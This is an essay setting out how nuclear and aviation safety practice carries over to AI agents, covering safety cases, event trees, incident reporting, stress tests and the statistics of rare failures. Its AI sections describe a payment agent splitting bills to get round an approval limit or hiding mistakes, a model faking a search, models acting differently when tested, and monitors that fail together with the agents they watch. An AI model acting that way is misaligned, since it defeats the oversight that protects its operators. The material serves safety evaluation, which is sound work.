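American nuclear rules have traditionally been detailed, down to specific temperatures and doses. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation sets broader goals and expects the operator to write a safety case showing how it meets them. The safety case must show that risks are as low as reasonably practicable, which means the operator must keep making improvements until the cost of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to the safety it would add.

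For example, an operator might claim that a reactor will shut down safely in an earthquake, argue that its control rods fall into the core by gravity even when the building shakes, and support the argument with test results and inspection records. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear body, similarly defines a safety case as a collection of arguments and evidence for the safety of a facility or activity, normally with a statement of how confident its authors are. The operator must update the case as the plant ages and changes.

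This approach is weak because the company writes the case for a conclusion it already wants. Fourteen people died when a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan. Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 inquiry found that the people who wrote its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and had missed the fire hazard that destroyed it.

Some researchers want AI developers to write similar documents. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests that a developer could submit one before a large training run. Ortega (2025), in *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, would require a "national security case" before public release and would count any event that weakens a claim in it as an incident. This would help define incidents. If the case for a payment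 agent included a claim that the agent could not get round its approval limit, splitting a bill to stay under that limit would be reportable. Ortega's proposal covers only national security threats from frontier systems, but the same rule could work more widely. However, a vague case would make very few events reportable.

### Defence in depth

Nuclear engineers assume that any single protection can fail, so they place several in a row. This is called defence in depth. The fuel is a ceramic that retains most radioactive material, and sealed metal tubes hold the fuel. The tubes sit inside a thick steel vessel, and the vessel sits inside a containment building. The IAEA applies the same idea to the whole plant, with five levels of defence:

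1. Prevent faults through careful design and construction.
2. Detect faults and bring the plant back to normal.
3. Control design-basis accidents with emergency systems.
4. Limit the damage from accidents worse than the design basis.
5. Protect the public if radioactive material escapes.

In March 1979, about half of a reactor's core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The containment building held, and people nearby received very small doses of radiation.

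The layers help much less if one event can disable several of them. In March 1975 a worker at Browns Ferry in Alabama used a candle to look for air leaks and set fire to the insulation around some cables. The fire burned for about seven hours and disabled much of the emergency cooling equipment, because cables for supposedly separate systems ran close together. Operators still managed to cool the core, and the NRC later wrote new rules on fire protection and cable separation.

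### Calculating the risk of core damage

Design-basis analysis is used to check whether a plant can survive a chosen accident, while probabilistic risk assessment estimates how often accidents of all kinds would damage the core. The NRC's Reactor Safety Study, which Norman Rasmussen led, established the probabilistic method in 1975 and estimated about one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years. An independent review in 1978 endorsed the method but found that the study had greatly understated its uncertainties.

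An *event tree*, one of the main tools, starts with something going wrong and then branches on whether each safety system works. Suppose, with invented but plausible numbers, that a plant loses grid power once in 25 years, or 0.04 times a year. Two diesel generators should then start, but one time in 200 both fail. A pump driven by the reactor's steam can still cool the core for several hours until its batteries run down, but it fails one time in ten.

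If both diesel generators have failed, the staff must restore power. They fail to restore it in time in one of ten cases if the pump is running, and in half of cases if it isn't, when they have only about an hour.

| Diesels | Steam pump | Power restored in time? | Calculation | Frequency per year | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one works | Not needed | Not needed | 0.04 × 0.995 | 0.0398 | Core safe |
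| Both fail | Works | Yes | 0.04 × 0.005 × 0.9 × 0.9 | 0.000162 | Core safe |
| Both fail | Works | No | 0.04 × 0.005 × 0.9 × 0.1 | 0.000018 | Core damage |
| Both fail | Fails | Yes | 0.04 × 0.005 × 0.1 × 0.5 | 0.00001 | Core safe |
| Both fail | Fails | No | 0.04 × 0.005 × 0.1 × 0.5 | 0.00001 | Core damage |

Adding the two rows that end in core damage gives 0.000028 per year, or about one in 36,000 reactor-years. A full assessment does the same for pipe breaks, fires, earthquakes and other starting events, then adds up the results. The NRC's benchmark for the total is about one in 10,000 reactor-years, so the figure for this one type of power failure equals 28% of that. The benchmark guides decisions, but a plant that exceeds it does not automatically lose its licence.

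The tree underestimates the risk if it leaves out an important event. Suppose that a flood expected once in 1,000 years would cut the grid connection and disable both the diesels and the batteries. Nearly every protection in the table would fail at once, so the flood alone would damage the core almost once in 1,000 years, which is close to ten times the benchmark.

The accident record is too short to check such figures closely. At the benchmark rate, 4,000 reactor-years would produce 0.4 core-damage accidents on average, with about a one-in-three chance of at least one. The United States has had one at a large commercial plant, Three Mile Island. Worldwide, five large power reactors have suffered core melts in roughly 20,000 reactor-years, or one per 4,000 reactor-years. But three of the five melted at Fukushima in the same flood, and the Chernobyl reactor was a Soviet design that the NRC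 would not have licensed.

### Reports within hours, then within 60 days

American reactor operators must report certain events to the NRC, whereas pilots' reports to NASA are voluntary. *§ 50.72 Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors*, in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), sets the deadlines for telephoning the NRC.

| Deadline | Examples of events |
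|---|---|
| 1 hour | The operator declares an emergency, or deliberately departs from the plant's safety limits as emergency rules allow |
| 4 hours | The operator begins a shutdown that the licence requires; the reactor's protection system shuts it down unexpectedly; the company plans a news release about a safety matter |
| 8 hours | A main safety barrier is seriously degraded; a fault could have prevented a vital safety system from working; a contaminated person goes to hospital |

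The operator must also report the results of any later analysis and any plant behaviour that it does not understand. If the NRC asks, the operator must keep a line open to the agency throughout the event. According to NRC guidance, these calls allow the agency to act immediately if necessary and to answer worried members of the public.

The eCFR's *§ 50.73 Licensee event report system* requires a written report within 60 days of an event's discovery. The operator must describe what happened and list the cause of each failure or human error, if known, the make and model of failed parts, similar earlier events at the plant, and planned corrections. The report must be clear to someone who knows reactors but not that particular plant.

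The written reports also cover many near misses. The operator does not have to report the failure of a single component if a backup was available, but it generally must report any single cause that disabled two supposedly independent parts of a safety system, even if the system was not needed at the time. Analysts can use these reports to study common-cause failures before one contributes to an accident.

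The rapid calls may matter less for learning. In a 2021 NRC notice, several industry commenters said they relied mainly on the written reports, NRC documents and an industry database. *Reporting Requirements for Nonemergency Events at Nuclear Power Plants* (Furstenau, 2024) set out an NRC staff proposal to drop some of the non-emergency calls, and the agency included changes to these calls in a wider proposal in September 2026. Ortega uses the NRC system as a template for AI and proposes a 24-hour deadline, though even that may be slow when an agent is still causing damage.

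The IAEA and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency introduced the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale in 1990 to tell the public how serious an event is. Levels 1 to 3 are incidents and levels 4 to 7 are accidents, and each level is roughly ten times as severe as the one below. Three Mile Island was rated level 5, and Chernobyl and Fukushima level 7. An event can reach level 3 without harming anyone if it leaves little protection against an accident, as happened at Davis-Besse in 2002. Early ratings can be badly wrong. Japan first rated Fukushima level 4 and took a month to raise it to 7.

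The IAEA also runs three reporting systems for specialists, one each for power plants, fuel facilities and research reactors. Wei and Heim, who describe these systems, suggest that AI reporting could likewise use separate systems for different parts of the supply chain.

### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, and the operators misread the signs and reduced the emergency cooling water. The reactor was at low power, and they found the problem in time. An engineer at the company that had designed the reactor warned colleagues that other plants needed clearer instructions, but none went out. Eighteen months later a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island. Like the crew of TWA Flight 514, the operators there had not been warned, and they made the same mistake as those at Davis-Besse.

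American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979. INPO collects operating experience, accredits training programmes and evaluates each plant about every two years. A team that includes staff from other companies' plants spends around two weeks watching people work, then discusses its findings with the plant's managers. INPO grades the plant from 1 (the best) to 5.

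INPO influences companies partly through embarrassment, because chief executives learn how their competitors' plants have scored. It cannot fine a company or close its plant, but the industry's mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, requires its members to belong to INPO and considers the grades when it sets premiums. Companies also have a reason to care about safety at each other's plants, because the Price-Anderson Act makes all reactor owners contribute if one has a very costly accident.

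Joseph Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), argues that INPO also needed the NRC's backing. INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant for years, with little effect on the leaders of the company that ran it. After the NRC closed the plant, INPO's president wrote a scathing letter to the company's board, and the company's top executives soon left.

The industry's record improved in the years that followed. Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to less than one by the late 1990s. INPO probably contributed, but the NRC also tightened its rules, and operators gained experience. Market incentives may have helped too. In *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014), Catherine Hausman found that safety did not deteriorate, and improved on some measures, after utilities sold plants to companies that earned more when their reactors ran reliably.

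INPO keeps its plant evaluations confidential, which encourages staff to be frank but prevents outsiders from judging whether the grades are accurate. Peer reviews can also be too narrow. Fukushima's operator belonged to INPO's international counterpart, the World Association of Nuclear Operators, whose reviews before 2011 focused on how people ran plants, not on whether the design could withstand a large tsunami.

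### The European stress tests of 2011 and 2012

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut the Fukushima Daiichi plant off from the grid, and its diesel generators started as planned. Less than an hour later, a tsunami roughly 14 metres high flooded the plant, which was designed for a tsunami of about 6 metres. The flood knocked out all but one of the generators and much of the other electrical equipment, and three reactors overheated and melted.

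Two weeks later, the leaders of the European Union's member states asked for a safety review of all the Union's nuclear plants. The review covered more than 140 reactors and was the first of its kind, according to the Stress Test Peer Review Board's *Stress tests performed on European nuclear power plants* (2012). Switzerland and Ukraine also took part.

The stress tests were engineering studies, not physical trials, of how much worse conditions could get before operators lost control of a plant's fuel. Operators examined earthquakes, floods and extreme weather beyond what their plants were designed to withstand. They also looked for what World Nuclear News' *Stress tests on the home straight* calls "cliff-edge" factors, points beyond which a serious accident becomes unavoidable. For example, a plant might cope with floodwater up to a doorway but lose all its switchgear if the water rose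 a few centimetres higher.

Operators then had to assume that the plant lost its grid connection, then its ordinary backup generators, and finally any other source of alternating current. They also had to assume that it lost access to the river or sea water that cools it, first alone and then together with the loss of power. At each stage, they calculated how long staff would have before the fuel was damaged. They had to assume that heavy equipment could not reach the site for 72 hours, or light equipment for 24 hours.

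The tests considered these failures regardless of how likely they were. This made them a useful complement to probabilistic risk assessment, in which an analyst can dismiss a sequence of failures by assigning it a very low probability. Fukushima had shown how wrong such estimates could be.

The operators finished their assessments by the end of October 2011. National regulators reviewed them and produced their own reports by the end of December. International experts then questioned the regulators and visited each country in teams of eight, as NucNet's *Final Stress Test Report Highlights Four Main Areas for Improvement* describes. 80 reviewers from 24 nations assessed 17 national reports, according to *Stress tests and Peer Review Process* (2012), by the European Commission and ENSREG, the group of European nuclear regulators. ENSREG endorsed the results in April 2012.

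The European Commission's *Communication on the comprehensive risk and safety assessments* (2012) concluded that safety standards were generally high but that almost all plants needed improvements. It found that operators had not calculated earthquake risk to current standards for 54 reactors, or flood risk for 62. Operators of 81 reactors did not keep emergency equipment where it would survive widespread destruction. Thirty-two reactors had no filtered vents to relieve pressure in the containment building, and 24 had no backup control room. National regulators found no technical reason to close any plant. The Commission estimated the improvements would cost between €30 million and €200 million per reactor.

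Each country drew up an action plan, which other countries reviewed in 2013 and again in 2015. France made some of the largest changes. Its regulator required a "hardened core" of equipment that could survive extreme events, including an extra, protected diesel generator for each reactor. The operator, EDF, set up a rapid-response force that can bring pumps, generators and trained staff to a damaged plant within 24 hours. In 2014 the European Union required joint reviews of a chosen safety topic at least every six years.

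Critics thought the tests were too lenient. Wenisch and Becker (2012) examined the results plant by plant in *Critical Review of the EU Stress Test performed on Nuclear Power Plants*, a study for Greenpeace. In its summary of the study, WISE, an anti-nuclear group, objects that the tests had no criteria for passing or failing, and that the people who carried out and checked them were not impartial. Critics also complained that the tests gave little attention to ageing equipment, the quality of everyday safety management, or evacuation plans for people living nearby.

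The treatment of deliberate attacks was also contentious. Nuclear Engineering International reported that a separate group assessed how well the plants could resist them, but that the public report left out its conclusions. There are good reasons not to publish a plant's vulnerabilities, but the omission left the public unable to judge one of the risks that worried people most. It was also hard to reconcile with the claim by the French regulator ASN, in *Approval of the report on the results of stress tests*, that the process was open and transparent.

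The lack of a pass mark is easier to defend, because the tests were meant to find weaknesses in plants that already had licences, and a simple pass might have discouraged further work. The dependence on operators' own calculations is a more serious problem, because reviewers from other countries could question an analysis but had little time to repeat it. They had only a few months and visited each country for only a few days, so they were more likely to spot a missing backup control room than an underestimated flood.

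### What did nuclear regulation cost?

The cost of building American reactors rose steeply during the 1970s and 1980s. Charles Komanoff, in *Power Plant Cost Escalation* (1981), found that plants completed in 1978 cost 142% more per unit of capacity, after inflation, than plants completed in 1971, and attributed much of the increase to new safety requirements. The physicist Bernard Cohen argued in *The Nuclear Energy Option* (1990) that tightening regulation had quadrupled the cost of a plant. Regulators often introduced new rules during construction, so workers had to tear out finished work while the company paid interest on its loans.

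Later research found other causes. In *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction Call for a New Approach to Engineering Design* (2020), Eash-Gates and colleagues attributed more than half of the rise in costs between 1976 and 1987 to "soft" factors such as supervising labour. They also found that containment buildings more than doubled in cost between 1976 and 2017, only partly because of safety rules. Some soft costs may themselves result from regulation, since extra paperwork and inspections require more supervisors.

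International comparisons are inconclusive. *The costs of the French nuclear scale-up* (Arnulf Grubler, 2010) found that costs also rose in France, even though one state-owned company built standard designs under fairly stable rules. *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) found that costs fell in South Korea, which suggests that rising costs are not inevitable. Critics replied that the South Korean figures had not been independently audited and that the study left out interest during construction.

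More recent American projects point to poor management as well as regulation. Four reactors began construction under combined licences. The two in South Carolina were abandoned after nearly $10 billion had been spent, according to *New reactor licensing of U.S. commercial power reactors* by Beyond Nuclear, an anti-nuclear group. The other two, at Vogtle in Georgia, cost more than double the original estimate of $14 billion. Work had begun before the detailed design was complete, factories delivered faulty modules, and the reactor supplier, Westinghouse, went bankrupt. But Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* reports that the NRC now accepts that some of the design changes it reviewed at Vogtle may not have mattered for safety.

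Regulation clearly raised costs, and the evidence against changing the rules during construction is particularly strong. But nobody has convincingly separated regulation's share of the increase from the effects of poor management, high interest rates and unfinished designs. Estimates of what regulation cost also usually leave out its benefits. The rules that followed Browns Ferry and Three Mile Island made plants more expensive but addressed real failures.

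The United States has since decided to make licensing faster. The ADVANCE Act of 2024 told the NRC to treat efficiency as part of its mission. In May 2025 President Trump's Executive Order 14300 told it to rewrite its regulations and finish within 18 months, as the NRC's *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300* records. Several changes are now final:

- Reactor developers can use test data from demonstration projects of the Department of Energy or Department of War, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026). They must still identify differences that could affect safety.
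- Contested hearings, which often took years, should usually finish in about a year. They will run alongside the staff's technical review instead of waiting for it to end, as Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026) explains.

In November 2026 the NRC also announced a rule to focus the independent advisory committee on new designs and significant safety issues, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026).

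The largest proposal, from July 2026, runs to 553 pages. It would let operators use calculated core-damage frequencies to help justify making some changes to a plant without prior approval. This could save time on trivial changes, but more decisions would depend on calculations that may have left out hazards such as an unexpected flood. The proposal would also allow licence renewals of up to 40 years instead of 20. In July the NRC's chairman expected the commissioners to review the final version around the end of 2026 or early in 2027, later than the executive order's deadline.

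The NRC estimates that the proposal could save up to $1.86 billion, according to ANS's *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp*. That is less than a seventh of the cost overrun at Vogtle, although the estimate may not capture the full value of finishing plants sooner. NRC staff have also recommended cutting routine inspections at a typical reactor by 38%, to 1,245 hours a year. If the commissioners agree, inspectors will have less time to find faults while operators gain more freedom to make changes without prior approval.

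## How much a clean test can prove: the statistics of rare failures

The safety targets for aircraft and reactors concern failures too rare for any practical test to reveal, so engineers calculate the rates instead. Similarly, when an agent has passed every test, its developer can't tell from the results whether the agent is safe or the dangerous failure is too rare to have shown up yet.

### The rule of three

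Suppose an agent fails in a fraction p of its runs, and no run influences another. The chance of one clean run is 1 − p, so the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, statisticians rule out any failure rate that would have made the clean streak less than 5% likely. The highest rate they cannot rule out satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for more than about 30 runs this upper bound is close to 3/n, an approximation known as the rule of three.

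| Clean runs in a row | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures this would allow at a million runs a day |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 in 100 | 30,000 a day |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 300 a day |
| 1 million | 3 in a million | 3 a day |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 in about three years |

Ten thousand clean runs do not rule out 300 failures a day, though the true rate could be far lower, or zero.

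The same arithmetic applies to hours of flight. Showing that a failure happens less than once in a billion hours takes about three billion hours without one. A thousand aircraft flying without pause would need about 340 years to fly that long. If one failure occurred, the required total would rise to about 4.7 billion hours.

Agents are easier to test than aircraft in that a developer can run thousands of copies at once, and a clean run by any copy is evidence about all copies of the same version. Money then limits testing more than time does. If a run costs $1, showing a failure rate below one in a million costs $3 million, which a large developer could afford, but showing a rate below one in a billion costs $3 billion.

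### The case against relying on tests alone

Two papers from 1993 made the standard argument that testing cannot establish very high software reliability. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a flight computer with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Testers running a single copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see one failure. With 10,000 copies, they would still wait 114 years.

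Fixing bugs as they appear and extrapolating the improvement may not avoid the wait. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment, in which a program's failure rate per input fell from 98% after the first fix to less than 0.1% after the sixth. If the trend continued, 23 fixes would be enough, but the last of those bugs would be so rare that finding it would take about 340,000 years at ten inputs a second.

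Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by a different method. They asked what an observer with no prior opinion should believe after a system has run for t₀ hours without failing. Under their assumptions, the chance that it survives another t hours is t₀/(t₀ + t). A system that has run for a thousand hours without failing therefore has only an even chance of running for a thousand more, and the same holds for a billion hours.

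An observer who already has good reason to trust the system can claim more, but most of that confidence comes from the earlier trust. A developer's record justifies only a little of that trust. If a company's methods have produced ten suitably reliable systems out of ten, the same kind of reasoning gives the next one an 11 in 12 chance of being reliable enough, which leaves a 1 in 12 chance of falling short that few passengers would accept for flight software.

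Littlewood and Strigini also explained why stress tests are less informative for software than for structures. A wing that carries 1.5 times its expected load will also carry the normal load. Software usually fails because of a particular combination of events, not because a measurable strain is too high. A payment agent that resists a hundred elaborate forgeries may still accept a simple one. Stress tests are therefore good for finding faults but poor for estimating how often an agent will fail in ordinary use.

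The two researchers returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) and found that their basic message still held. Faster computers allowed much longer simulated tests, but the doubt then shifted to whether the simulations were realistic and could detect wrong answers. They also objected to readers who said they had set a fixed limit on the reliability that can be demonstrated, such as one failure in 10,000 uses. That limit depends on the system, the evidence and the budget.

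### What aviation relies on besides testing

Aviation engineers back up their tests with design analysis and, for software, with process standards. Under the main standard, DO-178, developers of the most critical software must trace their code to written requirements and show by testing that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. The standard uses these requirements instead of a numerical limit on software errors because there is no trusted way to estimate those errors.

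Littlewood and Strigini argued that aviation demanded a very low failure rate but certified software by methods that could not demonstrate it. Good practice probably reduces errors, but they complained in 2011 that the industry had collected little evidence of how much. Process standards are harder to apply to an AI agent. A reviewer can trace a line of flight software to a requirement, but can't do the same for a language model's billions of numerical settings, which nobody wrote one by one.

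British nuclear guidance was more cautious. Littlewood and Strigini reported in 1993 that it did not let a plant's designers assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. If the plant needed better protection, the designers had to provide it by other means. The same approach would suit many agents. For example, if a bank caps an agent's total daily payments, the worst possible loss no longer depends on how reliable the agent is.

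Aviation's other main protection is redundancy. Butler and Finelli gave an example in which three separately written programs vote on each action, so the system fails only if at least two are wrong at the same time. If each program fails independently once in a million executions, a system that executes once a second fails about once in 100 million hours. If the failures aren't independent, the chance of system failure in an hour could be anywhere from zero to about 1%.

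Separately written programs do not appear to fail independently. John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 versions of one program written separately and ran each on a million inputs. Multiple versions failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. One reason is that some inputs are harder than others, so when one program gets an input wrong, another is more likely to do so too.

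A long test can miss the risk of programs failing together. Butler and Finelli imagined programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours but fail together once in ten million hours. Testers could run them for a century and probably never see a joint failure. If they then assumed the programs failed independently, they would underestimate the risk by a factor of about 300.

### When safeguards fail together

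Reliability engineers often describe common-cause failure with a single number, β (beta), the share of each safeguard's failures that come from a shared cause. If two safeguards each fail with probability p, then

P(both fail) ≈ βp + [(1 − β)p]².

The first term covers shared causes, and the second covers separate failures that happen to coincide. Suppose an agent ignores a hidden malicious instruction 999 times in 1,000, and a monitor catches the resulting bad payment 999 times in 1,000. If their failures are independent, a bad payment gets through once in a million attempts. If a tenth of the failures share a cause, one gets through about once in 10,000.

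| Share of failures with a common cause (β) | Two safeguards both fail | Three safeguards all fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1 billion |
| 1% | 1 in 91,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 9,900 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 100% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

The last column assumes that a shared cause disables all three safeguards. With β at 10%, a third safeguard adds almost no protection, and the developer would gain more by making the first two less alike.

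If the agent and the monitor run on the same model, β could be high, because text that misleads one may well mislead the other. Using another company's model for the monitor should help, but perhaps less than expected. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, even after allowing for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) argues that a different maker or architecture is weak evidence that models fail independently, and that auditors should compare the models' behaviour directly.

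*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions, but these correlations cannot stand in for β. The study measured each error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. Two forecasters who always said 50% would therefore have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any flaw in reasoning.

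Common causes of failure matter even more when thousands of businesses use copies of one model. Suppose 10,000 firms use the same payment agent, and it mishandles a certain style of invoice. If such invoices arrive at random, the losses are scattered, and the developer may notice the first few in time to repair the fault. But a thief who discovers the fault can send such an invoice to all 10,000 firms on the same morning. The average failure rate from earlier tests would not predict these losses, because the thief does not choose invoices at random.

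### Do the assumptions hold for agents?

The rule of three is valid only if the test runs resemble real use, are independent, and come from the same system customers will get.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt by OpenAI to make tests more realistic. The researchers took past ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, cut each one off after a user's message, and had a new model write the next reply. They counted several kinds of misbehaviour in the replies to forecast the rates after release. The forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the actual rates.

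The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, or 21 times as high. They traced most of their large errors to differences between the test environment and the real one. Overall, the method was no more accurate than assuming that the new model would misbehave as often as the old one, but it was more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

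Realistic tests are harder to build for agents because what an agent does next depends on files, websites and other programs. Williams and colleagues used another model to imitate the tools in coding sessions by OpenAI's own staff. They gave it the original session, the code, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. A judging model mistook the imitation for the real session 49.5% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing. Without this extra material, the rate was 11.6%. The result is encouraging, but a model under test may detect clues that the judge missed and behave differently.

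Runs may not be independent when testers generate many of them from a few scenarios. Suppose that 10,000 clean runs consist of 100 scenarios repeated 100 times each. If failure depends almost entirely on the scenario, the test provides little more evidence than 100 independent runs, and the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3%, not 0.03%.

Running each scenario once is not enough either, because a model can answer the same request differently each time. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to several small models. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it produced only its single most likely response. When it produced 10,000 random responses to each request, it answered 74% of the requests harmfully at least once. Wording also mattered. For one request about spreading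 xenophobia, Phi-4's estimated chance of giving a harmful answer rose from about one in a million to 19% under the worst of 25 ordinary rewordings.

The system also changes often. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, the measured rate of extremist content in Williams and colleagues' data rose about 18-fold, from 0.1 to 2.0 cases per 100,000 replies. Misbehaviour rates often varied more within one release than between consecutive releases, though OpenAI also changed the models' standing instructions during that time. Littlewood and Strigini warned in 1993 that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that only another long clean run can show that it has not. Applied strictly, their warning means that every update resets the count of clean runs to zero. That is probably too harsh for a small change, but there is no agreed way to decide how much of the old evidence still counts.

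Testers also have to recognise failures. If an automated grader catches only half of them, the failure rate could still be 6 in 10,000 after 10,000 apparently clean runs. Williams and colleagues made a similar allowance when looking for new kinds of misbehaviour in about 700,000 replies. They assumed that their audit might miss anything that appeared fewer than ten times, and allowed for up to ten new kinds. This raised the lowest rate they could expect to detect to about 0.003%, nearly seven times the figure from the rule of three.

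### Forecasting failures that no test has shown

Counting only failures discards information, because some clean runs come much closer to failure than others. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these near failures to predict what will happen with many more queries. For each test query, they estimate p, the probability that the model's response shows the unwanted behaviour, then convert it to a score, −ln(−ln p), and rank the queries. According to extreme value theory, the branch of statistics used to study events such as record floods, the highest scores should often rise linearly with the logarithm of the number of queries. The researchers fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it to larger numbers of queries.

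Suppose the worst query in 100 has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer, and the worst in 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance. Under this method, each tenfold increase in queries multiplies the logarithm of this chance by two-thirds. The worst query in 10,000 would then have a chance of about 0.2%, and the worst in 100,000 about 1.7%. A developer could predict this increase in risk even if every test response had been harmless.

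Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models from 2024, using requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000 queries, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. Across all their test sizes, forecasts for the single worst query were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. These forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. The results are useful, but a factor of ten is a wide margin for a safety decision.

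The forecasts also covered at most a thousandfold increase in scale, and the test queries came from the same source as the later queries. The researchers used multiple-choice questions to study misaligned actions, such as seeking power. A model that picks the safe option in a multiple-choice question may not behave the same way when it has tools.

Estimating p for each query can take thousands of responses. Angell and colleagues need fewer because they use *importance sampling*. They alter the model's internal signals to make harmful answers more common, then correct for the change. If the altered model is 100 times as likely to give a certain harmful answer, each such answer counts as a hundredth of a case. With 500 responses, they could estimate probabilities of around 0.01%, whereas 500 clean responses from the unaltered model would rule out only rates above 0.6%. The method requires access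 to the model's internals and depends on an AI judge, and they tested it only on single replies.

For even rarer outputs, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) breaks an unlikely event into a chain of more likely steps. If there are three steps, and each has a 1 in 100 chance of happening once the previous one has, the whole chain has a one in a million chance. The method is meant to estimate probabilities as low as one in a billion, but for specific outputs rather than whole tasks.

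None of these methods can reveal much about a kind of input that is missing from the test. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, applied Jones and colleagues' method to real user prompts marked as toxic, to forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. They give the example of a dangerous prompt that occurs once in every hundred million prompts. A test of a million prompts would probably not include it, but it would appear about a hundred times in ten billion prompts of real use.

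As a remedy, Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model so that its worst failures follow the line. In a game where a model had to keep a password secret, this cut the average squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. The training needs safeguards, because a model can become more predictable by becoming worse. When they left them out and used a fixed set of test prompts, the forecasts improved, but the highest chance of leaking the password rose from about 11% to more than 50%. With the safeguards, the risk fell sharply. Their largest trained model had 8 billion parameters, and their only test on an agent was in a simple grid with traps, so the method is still unproven for frontier agents.

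## Experiments that stress-test AI agents before release

Any estimate of an agent's failure rate depends on which situations the testers thought to include. A stress test therefore starts with a list of ways the agent could do harm. The testers turn the list into scenarios, run each one many times and score what the agent does.

### How a stress test is built

For the manufacturer's payment agent, the hazard list might include paying a thief, bypassing the €10,000 approval limit and hiding a mistake. Testers then build a simulated workplace, often with another AI model playing the suppliers and managers. Next they add pressure, for example by having a manager demand payment by noon while the clerk is away.

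The scoring rule has to state exactly what counts as a failure. If testers count only lost money, they will miss an agent that tried to get round the limit and failed. They learn more by recording how far the agent went, that is, whether it looked for a way round the limit, prepared one, tried it or succeeded.

The pass mark should be fixed before the results come in, because a developer close to a launch date will be tempted to lower it. For example, the pass mark might be zero attempts to get round the limit in 3,000 runs. By the rule of three, an agent that passed could still make such an attempt as often as once in every 1,000 runs.

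Tests of what an agent can do are easier to interpret than tests of what it will do. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (December 2026) reported results from the hardest simulated corporate network used by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI). GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12 tests, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol completed none. The result shows that the newer model can break into a well-defended network, but not whether it would attack one without being asked. AISI calls that question a significantly harder scientific problem.

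### Deriving scenarios from a hazard analysis

Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for finding hazards that a brainstorming session might miss. Nancy Leveson, who also worked on the experiment with 27 versions of one program, developed it, and engineers use it in aviation, rail and car manufacturing. It looks for accidents that arise from the way parts of a system interact, even when no single part has broken. The analysis has four stages:

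1. List the losses to avoid and the hazardous conditions that could lead to them.
2. Draw a diagram of who or what can give commands to each part of the system, and what information comes back.
3. Ask how each command could be unsafe: if it is missing, if it is given when it should not be, if it comes at the wrong time, or if it lasts too long or stops too soon.
4. Work out what could cause each unsafe command.

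Suppose the command is "approve this payment", which a clerk must give for any payment above €10,000. The third stage leads directly to test scenarios.

| How approval can go wrong | Example | Scenario to test |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody gives it | The agent splits a bill into parts below the limit | A €40,000 bill is due today and the clerk is away |
| The clerk gives it when they should not | The agent's summary omits a change of bank details | A forged letter changes a supplier's account |
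| It comes too late | The money leaves before the clerk answers | The approval service takes an hour to respond |
| It lasts too long | One approval also covers later payments | A second invoice arrives from the same supplier |

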